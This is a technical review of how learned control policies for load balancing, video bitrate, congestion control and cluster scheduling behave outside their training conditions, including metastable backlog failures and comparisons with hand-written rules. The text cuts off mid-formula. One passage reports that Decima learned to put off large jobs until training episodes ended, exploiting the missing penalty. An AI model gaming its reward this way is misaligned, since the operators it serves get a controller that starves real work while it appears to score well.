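# Learned control policies outside their training conditions: how they fail in production computer systems, and what would make them safe to deploy

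## Learned control policies and the conditions they are trained for

Computer systems make many small decisions without human involvement. A web service picks a server for each incoming request, a video player picks the picture quality for the next few seconds, and a cluster of machines picks which waiting job to run. For decades engineers have written the controllers for these choices by hand. Such a rule-based controller can be as short as "send the request to the shortest queue". A learned control policy is a trained function, usually a small neural network, that maps what the controller observes to its next action. Learned policies often beat hand-written rules in tests, but it is much harder to say what they do in conditions that their training left out or rarely included. Researchers call these conditions out-of-distribution. They include unfamiliar observations, unfamiliar workloads,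 and changes in how the system itself behaves.

### State, action, reward and policy

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) defines the main terms for a video player, and the same terms apply to other controllers. At each step the controller observes a *state*, such as recent download speeds and the seconds of video waiting in the player's buffer. It then takes an *action*, which for Pensieve is choosing the quality of the next chunk of video. The system moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is high for a sharp picture and low for a frozen one. The *policy*, written π(s, a), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where a discount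 factor shrinks rewards that arrive later. Pensieve's discount factor is 0.99, so a decision is credited with its effects over roughly the next hundred steps.

Training by trial and error on real viewers would be slow, because the result of a choice is known only when the chunk arrives, several seconds later. *Park* (Mao, Negi and colleagues, 2019), a collection of computer-system problems packaged for reinforcement learning research, estimates that training one video-player agent this way would take more than ten years. Designers therefore train on recorded traces or in a simulator. Pensieve's simulator replays logs of real network speeds, calculates how long each chunk would take to download, and drains or fills a simulated buffer to match. It simulates 100 hours of video in ten minutes, and the whole training run takes about four hours.

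The designers then usually freeze the policy, so the live system runs the network without updating its weights. A frozen policy keeps giving the same response to the same observation, however many times the outcome is bad, until somebody retrains it.

### Four controllers

Four examples recur below. Hongzi Mao and Mohammad Alizadeh of MIT co-wrote the papers behind all of them, so the results do not independently confirm one another.

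The simplest example is the load balancer in Park. When a job arrives, the policy receives the job's size and the amount of work queued at each server, then chooses a server for the job. The default set-up has ten servers, the fastest seven times as fast as the slowest, running at 90% of their total capacity. The usual hand-written rule is to join the shortest queue. For servers of unequal speed, Mao and colleagues refine this rule by dividing each queue by the server's processing rate and picking the server with the lowest result.

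Pensieve, the video bitrate selector, uses more inputs: the speed and duration of the last eight downloads, the size of the next chunk at every available quality, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the quality of the last chunk. In the main experiments, it chooses among six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. One rule-based alternative aims to keep at least 5 seconds of video in the buffer and picks the top quality when the buffer holds more than 15 seconds. Another averages the last five download speeds and picks the highest quality that fits under the average. The strongest alternative, robustMPC, plans five chunks ahead using a deliberately low forecast of download speed.

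A congestion controller sets how fast a computer sends data into a network whose capacity is unknown. Park's version observes throughput, delay and packet loss, and every 10 milliseconds it sets a sending pace and a limit on the data in flight. The baseline is TCP Vegas, a rule from the 1990s designed to keep about three packets waiting at the slowest link. The learned controller trained much better once the designers limited its actions to between 0.2 and 2 times the average output of Vegas.

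*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes Decima, the cluster scheduler, which is the most elaborate of these policies. Decima was built for Spark, a framework that splits large data-processing jobs into stages, some of which must wait for the output of others. For every stage, Decima receives the number of tasks left, their average duration and how many worker processes are busy or free. It then chooses which stage runs next and how many workers that stage's job may hold. The penalty after each action is the time elapsed multiplied by the number of unfinished jobs, so four jobs waiting for two seconds add eight points. A lower total penalty means that jobs finish sooner on average.

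Spark runs jobs first come, first served by default, and a fair scheduler that divides the workers equally among jobs does better. The strongest rule compared with Decima was a weighted version of the fair scheduler, whose weights were retuned for each experiment and usually gave small jobs more workers than large ones. On a 25-machine cluster, Decima's average completion time for batches of jobs was 21% lower than that rule's.

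### Why a computer system is harder to learn than a game

The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in games. *Park* (Mao, Negi and colleagues) explains why the methods do not transfer easily to computer systems. Much of what happens in a queueing system depends on outside events, such as job arrivals. Suppose a load balancer takes the same action in the same state twice, and a burst of large jobs follows the first time but a trickle of small ones the second. The rewards differ widely for reasons unrelated to the action, and the training algorithm cannot separate the effect of the action from the effect of the arrivals. Decima's training avoided this problem by replaying the same sequence of arrivals several times and comparing only runs that shared a sequence, which is easy in a simulator and impossible with live traffic.

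Production systems also run continuously, whereas training usually proceeds in episodes that end. In production, a large job on a slow server can delay small jobs that arrive long afterwards, beyond any discounting window. Mao and colleagues found that if Decima could predict the end of a training episode, it learned to put off large jobs until then, because jobs left unfinished at the end carried no penalty. In continuous operation, this policy starved large jobs indefinitely. Ending training episodes at random times fixed the problem.

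In some regions of the state space, a policy has nothing to learn from. Once a congestion controller sends faster than the link can carry, the network queue fills up, and every rate above capacity then scores equally badly. To drain the queue, the controller must hold a low rate for several steps in a row, which rarely happens in random experiments. In real systems, the state can also be out of date by the time the policy receives it, which typically does not happen in a simulator.

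Computer systems also have advantages as a setting for learned control. Experiments in software cost less than experiments on robots, and most system problems already have a sensible hand-written rule that engineers can read and debug, and that could take over when inputs drift. On Park's twelve problems in 2019, learned policies beat the existing methods in several cases where researchers had developed techniques specific to the problem, but they did not perform robustly in many others.

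### Three ways of leaving the training conditions

In each of these systems, the next state depends on the current state, the action, and whatever arrives from outside. Conditions can change separately in any of these three.

A policy's inputs can change while the machines work exactly as before, for example when traffic doubles or the mix of job sizes shifts. Park's load balancer, trained on a mixture of small and large jobs, learned to keep one server free for the small ones. When the mixture changed, the reserved server was wasted capacity. Decima was trained on jobs that arrived every 75 seconds on average. When tested on jobs that arrived every 45 seconds, it performed worse than the tuned rule that it otherwise beat.

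**New system behaviour.** Here the same action in the same state leads somewhere else. Servers slow down because of a failing disk or a bad software update, say. The state that Park's load balancer receives contains queue sizes and no server speeds, so the policy can only have absorbed the speeds into its weights during training. If a server drops to half its speed, the next observation looks perfectly ordinary. (The hand-written rule that divides by processing rate is exposed in the same way if nobody updates the rates.)

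A single server setting can make real downloads behave differently from those in Pensieve's simulator. The simulator assumes that every video chunk downloads at the full recorded speed of the network, but a common server setting makes a connection start slowly again after an idle pause. When Mao and colleagues tested this on a 6-megabit link, low-quality chunks downloaded more slowly than the link allowed. With the setting off, the speed no longer depended on the quality chosen. They recommend turning it off, which makes real downloads match the simulator's assumption.

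A policy's own errors can put it in unfamiliar states even when outside conditions stay the same. For example, if a bitrate selector requests a video chunk that is too large, the buffer runs low and the policy must make its next choice with almost no video buffered. This state may have been rare in training if the policy normally performs well. A poor choice there drains the buffer further.

The three often arrive together. A load spike lengthens the queues, the policy handles long queues badly, and its mistakes make them longer.

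### How small errors compound

The best-known result on self-inflicted states comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. Let e be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to e × T². If errors did not affect later states, the excess would be at most e × T. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the e × T² bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

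If a policy has an error rate of one in a thousand and runs for 100 steps, its expected extra loss without feedback is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. With feedback, the upper bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10, which is a hundred times as large and a tenth of the maximum possible loss over 100 steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches where the square comes from. The probability that the policy makes its first mistake at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at that step and every later one, for a total of T − t + 1. Weighting each total by its probability and summing gives an expected cost of about 4.9 for the numbers above, roughly half the bound. This expected cost also grows with the square of T as long as e × T is small. The total cost cannot exceed T, because no step costs more than 1. At one error in a thousand, the bound reaches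 T after 1,000 steps. For a congestion controller that acts every 10 milliseconds, this is ten seconds of operation, after which the bound is higher than the maximum possible cost.

Whether the excess cost grows with the square of T in practice depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to total future cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The excess is then at most u × e × T, where e is now the error rate on the states the *learned* policy visits. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant; otherwise u can be as large as T, which makes the bound grow with the square of T again. In a queueing system, how quickly the expert could recover depends largely on how much spare capacity there is to clear the backlog.

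The DAgger algorithm tries to lower the error rate in the states the learned policy reaches. It runs the policy, records what the expert would have done in those states, adds those answers to the training data, and trains again. This helps when the policy can recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, even an algorithm that can question the expert during training cannot improve on plain copying.

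The analysis above covers only imitation, and it describes a worst case. The four controllers learned by reinforcement, so during training they visited the states their own mistakes produced and were penalized for them. This should make them more robust than policies that only imitate, but training can still leave out some of those states. An untrained Decima, for example, cannot keep up with arriving jobs, and a queue builds up in almost every early episode. Its designers ended those episodes early because, they wrote, such overloads "will not occur with a reasonable policy". This was a sensible way to save training time, but it gave Decima little practice at clearing a deep backlog, which is the state a severe load spike would leave it in. The figure e × T² does not apply to such a policy, but its mistakes can still compound when they lead to states that training skipped.

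### What training leaves open

Why expect bad behaviour in a state that training skipped, rather than some reasonable extension of the good behaviour nearby? Sometimes the extension is reasonable. The trouble is that nothing in the training procedure requires it to be. The core of Pensieve's update rule is

θ ← θ + α Σₜ ∇θ log π(sₜ, aₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ)

where θ stands for the network's weights, α for the step size, and A for how much better the action turned out than the policy's average action in that state. Each update makes actions that did well more probable. The sum runs over the steps that the simulator actually went through, and a state that never came up contributes no term. Imagine two networks that behave identically in every visited state and differently everywhere else. They earn the same rewards, so the rewards give no ground for preferring one to the other.

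The network still produces an output in the unvisited states, because all states share the same weights. A lookup table with one entry per state would leave the entries for unvisited states at their starting values, but every update a network receives for a familiar state also shifts its output in unfamiliar ones. The output in those states depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and chance events during training. It also looks normal from outside, because the last layer turns whatever it receives into probabilities over the permitted actions, so the controller always returns a legal action.

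Sharing weights also makes learned policies useful beyond their exact training data. Mao and colleagues trained one version of Pensieve only on artificial network traces, and its average score on real traces came within 1.6% to 10.8% of the score of the version trained on real ones. However, the artificial traces had average speeds from 0.2 to 4.3 megabits per second, and the real ones mostly fell in the same range. The experiment is therefore good evidence about new networks within the range that training covered, but only weak evidence about networks outside it.

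A policy can have a high average score and still act badly in states the test rarely visits, because the average weights each state by how often the test visits it. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and one test step in 10,000 falls in a particular set of states. A policy that does as badly as possible in those states lowers its average by at most 0.0001, which is too little to notice. If conditions change and half of all steps fall in those states, the same policy can lose up to 0.5.

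A test score doesn't measure how a policy performs under conditions missing from the test data. Pensieve's designers kept only network traces with an average speed below 6 megabits per second and a minimum above 0.2, to avoid cases where the choice of video quality is trivial or no quality is sustainable. They then split these traces at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Neither set includes a connection that drops below 0.2 megabits per second, so Pensieve's score on that test set doesn't reflect how it handles such connections.

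## How a backlog grows until it cannot be cleared

When a connection falls outside Pensieve's training range, one viewer's video may freeze, and the harm ends when the video does. A controller for shared servers can do more lasting harm, because its bad decisions leave a backlog of unfinished work that delays everyone who arrives later. In some systems, a long backlog also creates extra work, so it keeps growing even after the original problem is gone.

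### When a queue is stable

A queue is stable if its long-run average length is finite. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, state the condition as

lim sup (T → ∞) of (1/T) Σₜ E[qₜ] < ∞

where qₜ is the backlog at time step t, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over the first T steps. In words, the average backlog over longer and longer periods has to stay below some fixed number.

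Ordinary servers can clear a backlog only if work arrives more slowly than they can finish it. Suppose the servers can finish 1,000 requests a second and 900 arrive. They can clear a burst that leaves 500 requests waiting in five seconds, because they have capacity for 100 more requests a second than arrive. If 1,010 arrive each second instead, the backlog grows by 10 a second, or 864,000 a day.

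The controller can affect both sides of that comparison, by wasting capacity or by adding work. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the waste with one server and two queues. At each step the controller picks a queue to serve, and the step is wasted if it picks an empty queue while jobs wait in the other. A controller that wastes a fifth of its steps this way has only 80% of its nominal capacity. That is still enough when work arrives at 60% of nominal capacity, so the waste may go unnoticed. If arrivals rise to 90%, the neglected queue grows without limit, even though the controller wastes the same share of its steps as before.

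Reinforcement learning surprisingly often produces controllers that let a backlog keep growing. Pavse and colleagues trained agents with the total queue length as the penalty. The agents often learned policies whose queues drifted upwards, even though an unstable policy has an infinite long-run average penalty and so cannot be the best one. This happened partly because random arrivals obscure the effect of each action, as they do in load balancing. For example, choosing to serve an empty queue may leave the total unchanged and so look harmless. In the first batch of experience, the training algorithm rated these destabilising actions only 0.09 standard deviations worse than average. Adding a penalty for each increase in the total widened the gap to 0.25.

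*QGym* (2024), a benchmark for controllers of queueing networks, provides similar evidence. Unmodified PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to stabilise the network in every setting. Starting it as a copy of a stabilising policy helped, but it still performed worse than traditional methods. It outperformed them in most cases only after the researchers prevented it from leaving a server idle while work waited. On larger problems, such as a model of a hospital, it still performed worse after more than 5 million training steps.

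A ban on idling deals with wasted capacity, but a controller that adds work can still make the queue grow while every server is busy all the time.

### A worked example with hedged requests

A hedged request is a second copy of a request, which a proxy sends to another server when the first copy is slow. The user gets whichever answer arrives first. This protects users from a server that happens to be slow, but the second copy also uses capacity.

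Whether copying requests reduces latency depends on how busy the system is. *Low latency via redundancy* (2013) analyses a simple model in which the system immediately copies every request. Copying always shortens the average response time below a threshold load, but above it the extra work outweighs the benefit. If copying adds no overhead for the client, the paper's evidence suggests that the threshold is above 25% of capacity, however service times vary. The threshold cannot exceed 50% when every request is sent twice, because the doubled load would then fill the servers. *When Do Redundant Requests Reduce Latency?* (2013) proves that, for certain distributions of service time, average latency on fully loaded servers is lowest when clients send no redundant requests.

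A proxy that waits for a timeout before it hedges sends fewer copies. If λ requests arrive per second, the proxy hedges a share h of them, and the servers can finish C copies per second, the queue is stable only if

λ × (1 + h) < C

As the backlog grows, h rises because requests wait longer and more of them pass the timeout.

Suppose a pool of servers can finish 1,000 copies a second, the hedging timeout is 50 milliseconds, and nothing cancels the slower copy. Suppose also that half of all requests take longer than 50 milliseconds even with no queue, a high share chosen to keep the numbers round. At 300 requests a second, the servers receive 450 copies a second and are less than half busy. Even if the proxy hedged every request, they would receive only 600, so any backlog would clear. Training at this load can therefore favor the 50-millisecond timeout without exposing the policy to the overload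 it can cause. At 600 requests a second, the same timeout produces 900 copies a second, which the servers can still handle with little capacity to spare.

Now traffic rises to 700 requests a second for two seconds and then returns to 600.

| Period | Requests per second | Share hedged | Copies per second | Copies waiting at the end | Wait for a new arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 600 | half | 900 | 0 | none |
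| First second of the spike | 700 | half | 1,050 | 50 | 50 ms |
| Second second of the spike | 700 | all | 1,400 | 450 | 450 ms |
| The following minute | 600 | all | 1,200 | 12,450 | 12.45 s |

The turning point comes after one second. Fifty copies are waiting, the pool needs 50 milliseconds to work through them, and this is as long as the timeout. From then on every request is late before a server has even started on it, so the proxy hedges all of them and the backlog grows by 400 copies a second. When the spike ends, 1,200 copies still arrive each second and the pool finishes 1,000. The backlog keeps growing by 200 a second, at a level of traffic that the pool handled without trouble three seconds earlier. (In a real pool the hedged share would climb gradually instead of jumping from half to all, which would shift the turning point without removing it.)

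At 600 requests a second, the pool can run indefinitely with no backlog or with one that keeps growing, depending on what happened in the last few seconds. If the spike had ended just before the wait reached 50 milliseconds, the arrival rate would have returned to 900 copies a second and the backlog would have cleared in half a second. If an operator had switched hedging off at the end of the spike, the 450 waiting copies would have drained in just over a second. If the operator had done so a minute later, draining the backlog would have taken about 31 seconds. With hedging left on, the backlog cannot shrink until traffic falls below 500 requests a second, and even at 400 it needs about a minute to clear.

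Cancelling the slower copy would help considerably in this example, because most duplicates would still be queued when their originals finished. But cancellation does not break every loop of this kind. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) examines retries, in which a client gives up on a slow attempt and sends the request again, in an overloaded engine that serves a large language model. After a pulse of extra load, calls arrived at 0.6 of the engine's estimated capacity. Even though cancellations reached the engine, it did not recover in the next 720 seconds, because retries kept refilling its queue.

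### Failures that outlast their trigger

Engineers call such a collapse a metastable failure. A temporary problem overloads a system, and the overload sustains itself after the problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the framework, drawing on years of running distributed systems at scale. In this framework, a system is *stable* when its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload, and *vulnerable* when it can handle its normal load but a temporary problem can cause a lasting failure.

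Operators usually run their systems in the vulnerable state on purpose, because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the traffic it can handle. Its queries time out, so the cache cannot refill, and the overload continues.

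Huang and colleagues also put numbers on the boundary between the two states. They define amplification as the total load on the system divided by the load that users actually send. If overload leaves the servers' own capacity unchanged, the system is safe from metastable failure whenever

normal load < normal capacity ÷ maximum amplification

In the hedging example the maximum amplification is 2, so the safe load is 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 requests a second, the same figure as above. A system running above its safe load can still recover if amplification during the trigger stays below normal capacity divided by normal load, which is about 1.67 at 600 requests a second. The pool could have survived the first second of the spike, when hedging half the requests gave an amplification of 1.5, but not the next second, when hedging all of them gave 2.

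To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports. They identified 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were of this type. Retries sustained more than half of the public incidents. In December 2021, for instance, a planned expansion at Amazon Web Services overloaded a network, connections timed out, and the retries added further load. That outage lasted more than nine hours. Across all the incidents, outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. In more than half the cases, engineers had to shed load by throttling requests, dropping them or otherwise reducing the work reaching the system.

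In the incident at Twitter, the backlog reduced the servers' capacity instead of adding work. During a peak load test, long queues filled the servers' memory. The servers then spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory that programs no longer need. This slowed the jobs, which lengthened the queues further. The success rate stopped falling only after engineers shed enough load.

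Some of the classifications rest on judgement because incident reports often leave out the necessary detail, and Huang and colleagues mark several cases as only plausible. One listed case, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity, recovered by itself once the trigger was gone, so by their own definition it is an example of the stable state and not a metastable failure. The remaining cases still show that self-sustaining overload is a real and expensive problem at well-run companies.

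The loops in these incidents came from ordinary mechanisms such as retry rules, garbage collection and resource-intensive error handling. None of the incidents involved a learned control policy. In the hedging example, a hand-written rule with a fixed 50-millisecond timeout would fail in the same way as a learned policy with that timeout.

### What learning adds

An engineer can at least work out the worst case of a hand-written rule by reading it. A rule that allows two retries per request can at most triple the load, and if retries have no cap, no load is safe. Researchers have built more precise tools that also start from a known rule. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which combinations of queue size, arrival rate, service rate and retry policy make a retry storm possible. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025)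 combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable.

An engineer cannot tell from the code how a learned hedging policy will behave in a deep backlog, but the actions it is permitted to take still limit the load it can add. If the proxy can send only one duplicate of each request, the load at most doubles, whatever the policy outputs. However, relying on this limit means keeping traffic below half of capacity, so the operator pays for more than twice as many servers as the original requests need.

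A policy that observes the queue lengths could do better than the worst case by learning to stop hedging when the queues are long. To learn that, it needs practice with long queues, which are rare in a well-run system. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server, random arrivals and random service times, the probability of finding at least n jobs in the system is ρⁿ, where ρ is the load as a share of capacity. The probability of 50 jobs or more is about 8 in a trillion at 60% load and about 1 in 200 at 90% load. A policy trained at light load therefore almost never encounters a state that is fairly common at heavy load.

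*RL-QN* (2020) accounts for this rarity by learning a policy only for states below a backlog threshold, which the system visits often, and using a simple baseline controller for the rest. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021), a survey, warns that erratic load makes it risky to learn one part of the state space at the expense of the rest. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) shows that real load can be erratic. It plots the request rates of three services in a production cluster, and they change smoothly, abruptly or with no discernible pattern.

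When a queue grows longer than any in training, the network may have to generalise, in Pavse and colleagues' example, from queue lengths of 10 to 10,000, which neural networks are known to do badly. Wigmore and colleagues call it an *extrapolation loop* when poor actions lengthen the queue and the longer queue leads to more poor actions. The hedging example would have two loops at once, since a longer queue pushes more requests past the timeout and also makes the policy's choice of timeout less reliable.

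Training episodes can hide both. Wigmore and colleagues point out that resetting the simulator between episodes limits the extrapolation loop, but a live system may have no practical way to reset. Short episodes also make slow growth hard to see. Suppose a policy sends the pool 1,002 copies a second, two more than it can finish. At the end of a 30-second episode, 60 copies are waiting, and the average delay over the episode is 30 milliseconds, which ordinary fluctuations could easily mask. After a day, 172,800 copies are waiting and the delay is almost three minutes. Every finite episode has a finite average backlog, so a good score on short episodes cannot establish that a queue is stable.

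Training on the live system exposes the policy to the real load, but a policy that learns by trial and error has to try bad actions, and those actions can themselves build a backlog. *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues) reports this problem with a hedging policy for ten simulated servers, using request traces from a production cluster. One job in ten took ten times as long as normal. Every half second, the policy chose one of six timeouts between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or no hedging.

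In some training runs without protection, the agent never learned a useful policy and the queues grew past tens of thousands of jobs. Once every job took longer than 300 milliseconds, all six timeouts duplicated every job, and only the seventh option, no hedging, could drain the queues. While the agent was still exploring, the queues grew to lengths it had never seen, and it did not spend long enough at any one range of lengths to learn what worked there. The exploration itself created the backlog in these runs. They happened only occasionally, and in simulation, but they are the closest experimental counterpart to the worked example.

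Freezing the policy before deployment avoids that danger but brings back the mismatch between training and use. On one workload in the same study, a policy trained in advance on a different workload had a 95th-percentile latency (the delay that the slowest 5% of jobs exceed) 188% higher than a policy trained for that workload. On another workload, it was 38% higher.

### A learned policy that sheds load

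Learned control can also counter this kind of failure. In *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zha and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to decide when a service should turn requests away. Offline reinforcement learning fits a policy to existing logs, so the policy does not have to experiment on live traffic. They deployed it in a Java compute service with varied execution times and configurations. They report that it reacted faster than the alternatives, and that no alternative had both higher throughput and lower tail latency. It outperformed hand-written rules and policies trained by supervised learning.

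The result shows that learning can help with overload. Hand-written shedding rules tend to react after the overload has begun, and in the hedging example a one-second delay determines whether the pool recovers. Shedding is also more forgiving than hedging, because it can only remove work, while hedging can add work when there is no capacity for it. If a shedding policy sheds too much, users lose requests that the servers could have handled, but the queue still drains. If it sheds too little, the service does roughly as well as it would have without the policy.

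However, a policy trained on logs learns only from overloads the service has already been through, under the configuration it had then. A shedding policy may therefore fail to act during a kind of overload that is missing from its logs. Hamadanian and colleagues caution that even a policy trained on logs covering every state can go wrong if the live system later behaves differently.

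## Whether learned policies degrade more than hand-written rules

Hand-written rules can also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions, as with the fixed hedging timeout. An operator choosing between a learned policy and a rule therefore needs to know which degrades more when conditions change. People usually assume that the learned policy does. To test this, researchers have to expose both controllers to the same disturbance and use a rule that someone would actually run.

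### Nine predictions about three systems

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested the assumption on Decima, DeepRM and Rossi, three widely cited controllers. DeepRM, an earlier scheduler by Mao, Alizadeh and others, packs waiting jobs onto a cluster. Rossi, which Khilji and colleagues named after its lead author, is an autoscaler that adds and removes copies of a service, called replicas, as demand changes. It keeps its policy in a lookup table instead of a neural network and continues learning while it runs.

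They predicted that each of the three learned policies would lose to a hand-written rule under each of three disturbances, making nine predictions in all. They pre-registered the rule, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test, fixing them in writing before any disturbed run so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. For each system, they chose the strongest rule included in its released code.

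One disturbance was observation lag, the delay between a change in the system and when the controller receives it, which was 10 seconds for Rossi. Another made very long jobs more common by drawing service times from a distribution in which a few jobs take far longer than the rest. For Decima, this disturbance shifted the mix towards larger jobs, following a production trace from Alibaba. The last added small errors to the learned policy's inputs, calculated to push it towards a different action, while the rule still received the true state.

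Each test consisted of 30 paired runs, in which both controllers handled the same workload. A prediction held if the learned policy did worse than the rule. Seven of the nine predictions failed. The table shows the learned policy's lead over the rule, so a negative number means the rule did better. It also includes a later comparison of Rossi with a stronger rule.

| Comparison | Normal conditions | Observation lag | Longer jobs | Corrupted inputs |
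|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM and a packing rule (slowdown) | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi and the threshold rule in its simulator (cost) | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Rossi and an equivalent of the Kubernetes autoscaler (cost) | −31.6 | +23.0 | −52.4 | −36.8 |
| Decima and fixed partitioning (job completion time) | +3.0% | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Numbers can be compared only within a row or between the two Rossi rows, because the other rows use different units. The two predictions that held concern Rossi, where the learned policy already did worse than the threshold rule in normal conditions.

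### A rule that collapses

Seven of the nine predictions failed, but Khilji and colleagues reject the view that this is good news for learned control, mainly because of what happened to Rossi's opponent.

The threshold rule in Rossi's simulator compares the load on each replica with a limit. When its readings are 10 seconds old, it reacts to shortages it has already fixed and surpluses that have already gone. It swings between the smallest and largest permitted number of replicas, and the load repeatedly reaches about three times what the running replicas can handle. This oscillation accounts for most of Rossi's 965-unit lead.

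Operators have better rules than that, such as the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) that comes with Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running services on a cluster. Khilji and colleagues wrote an equivalent controller from the HPA's specification. It aims for a target load (50% in the main test), ignores deviations of less than 10%, and adds replicas immediately. Before removing any, it looks back over 300 seconds, so one outdated low reading does not make it shrink the service.

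With the same learned policy, workload and lag, Rossi's lead over this controller was 23 cost units, down from 965. In the other three conditions, including normal operation, the HPA equivalent cost 32 to 52 units less. Khilji and colleagues also tried eight combinations of target load and look-back window under lag, and Rossi's lead was small or absent in all of them. The HPA equivalent had the lower cost in five, and Rossi's largest lead was 62 units, at the most cautious setting.

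Rossi's results also depended on continued learning during the test. With the policy's table frozen, its cost in normal conditions rose from 204 to 609. Under lag, its cost was 234 units higher than the weak threshold rule's, whereas with learning it had been 965 units lower. The frozen result may be more relevant to neural-network policies that stop learning once deployed, although a lookup table cannot generalise between states as a network can.

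The cost figure gives little weight to how often a policy changes the configuration, which an operator would want to know. Missed service-level objectives have a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09, and configuration changes 0.01. In normal conditions, Rossi made about 1,500 changes in each test window, and the threshold rule made 56. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on changes to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead grew about fivefold. None of the weightings they tried changed the winner in any condition.

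### Decima and DeepRM

Decima's published advantage was 21% over a tuned fair scheduler on a 25-machine cluster. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima from its released code for the full training schedule and measured an advantage of 3.0%. These figures don't contradict each other because they come from different comparisons. Nobody can use the released code to confirm or refute the 21%, because it includes a simulator but no cluster, and the only traditional schedulers in its reference evaluation are fixed partitioning and first-come-first-served.

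At the strongest lag the simulator is calibrated for, Decima beat fixed partitioning in all 30 runs, by 24% to 40%. At a quarter of that strength, fixed partitioning was significantly better, winning 24 of 30 runs. Khilji and colleagues checked the code that generates the lag and found no error. Each strength uses its own random draw, so the results do not trace a smooth curve, but a study that tested only one strength could have found either method better, depending on the strength it chose.

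They also compared Decima with a scheduler of their own, which favours the job with the least work left and respects the dependencies between stages. Decima won in all four conditions, by much larger margins than it had over fixed partitioning. With corrupted inputs, for example, it beat the new scheduler by about 150,000 units and fixed partitioning by 2,001. By those figures, the new scheduler did worse than fixed partitioning in this simulator, although they describe it as the stronger opponent, so Decima's wins over it add little evidence.

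DeepRM's lead over the packing rule under lag comes partly from the test software. When lag left the rule without a usable decision, the software made it do nothing, which happened in 68.6% of the disturbed steps. Letting the rule start the first job that fits instead cut DeepRM's lead by about 63%, but the lead was still larger than in normal conditions.

The corrupted inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of states, yet its lead fell only from 24.5 to 23.6. Perhaps many of its actions are nearly equivalent, so a wrong choice does little harm. To check, Khilji and colleagues retrained DeepRM to choose among three jobs instead of ten, which should have made each mistake more harmful. Corrupted inputs still did no measurable harm, and the cause remains unknown. Khilji and colleagues calculated the corruptions to change single decisions, which is a milder test than searching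 for the inputs with the worst total outcome.

Three systems are a small sample, and DeepRM and Decima share authors. Only Rossi was compared with an equivalent of a controller that operators run. The simulators also leave out contention between programs, very short bursts and irregular timing, all of which matter in production. Khilji and colleagues argue that these omissions would undermine claims about absolute performance but not relative comparisons. Their argument holds for whether released code can reproduce a published claim, but it is less convincing for which controller is better, because contention or irregular timing could easily hurt one more than the other.

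### Other comparisons with the Kubernetes autoscalers

Developers of learned autoscalers often assume that hand-written rules cope worse with change than learned policies do. For example, *VERA* (2026), which describes a learned memory controller, argues that the default Kubernetes autoscalers need manual tuning for each application, react only after usage has crossed a limit, and adapt poorly to changing workloads.

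*KIS-S* (2025) reports that a policy trained entirely in simulation consistently outperformed threshold rules such as HPA. The real cluster was a single machine with one GPU and could run only one GPU replica at a time, which left the policy very little to scale. The policy also did best on predictable traffic, such as steady ramps and regular cycles, so the experiment is weak evidence about how it handles unexpected traffic.

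A third design, in *Learning to Remember* (2026), keeps HPA and adds a learned policy. The policy adjusts HPA's target load and the limit on incoming requests, and HPA still decides the number of replicas. A bad output leaves the autoscaler badly tuned, but its built-in safeguards still work. Tuning the target may help, since the choice of target and look-back window determined whether HPA or Rossi did better under lag.

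### How much change a scheduler can absorb

Decima's reversal shows that results can depend heavily on the size of the disturbance, which researchers have to pick in advance. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) instead fix a level of average performance that the operator would find unacceptable, then calculate the smallest change in conditions that would reduce performance to that level.

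Let P be the distribution of conditions in training, R the cost of one run, and y the unacceptable cost. The stability of a controller is then

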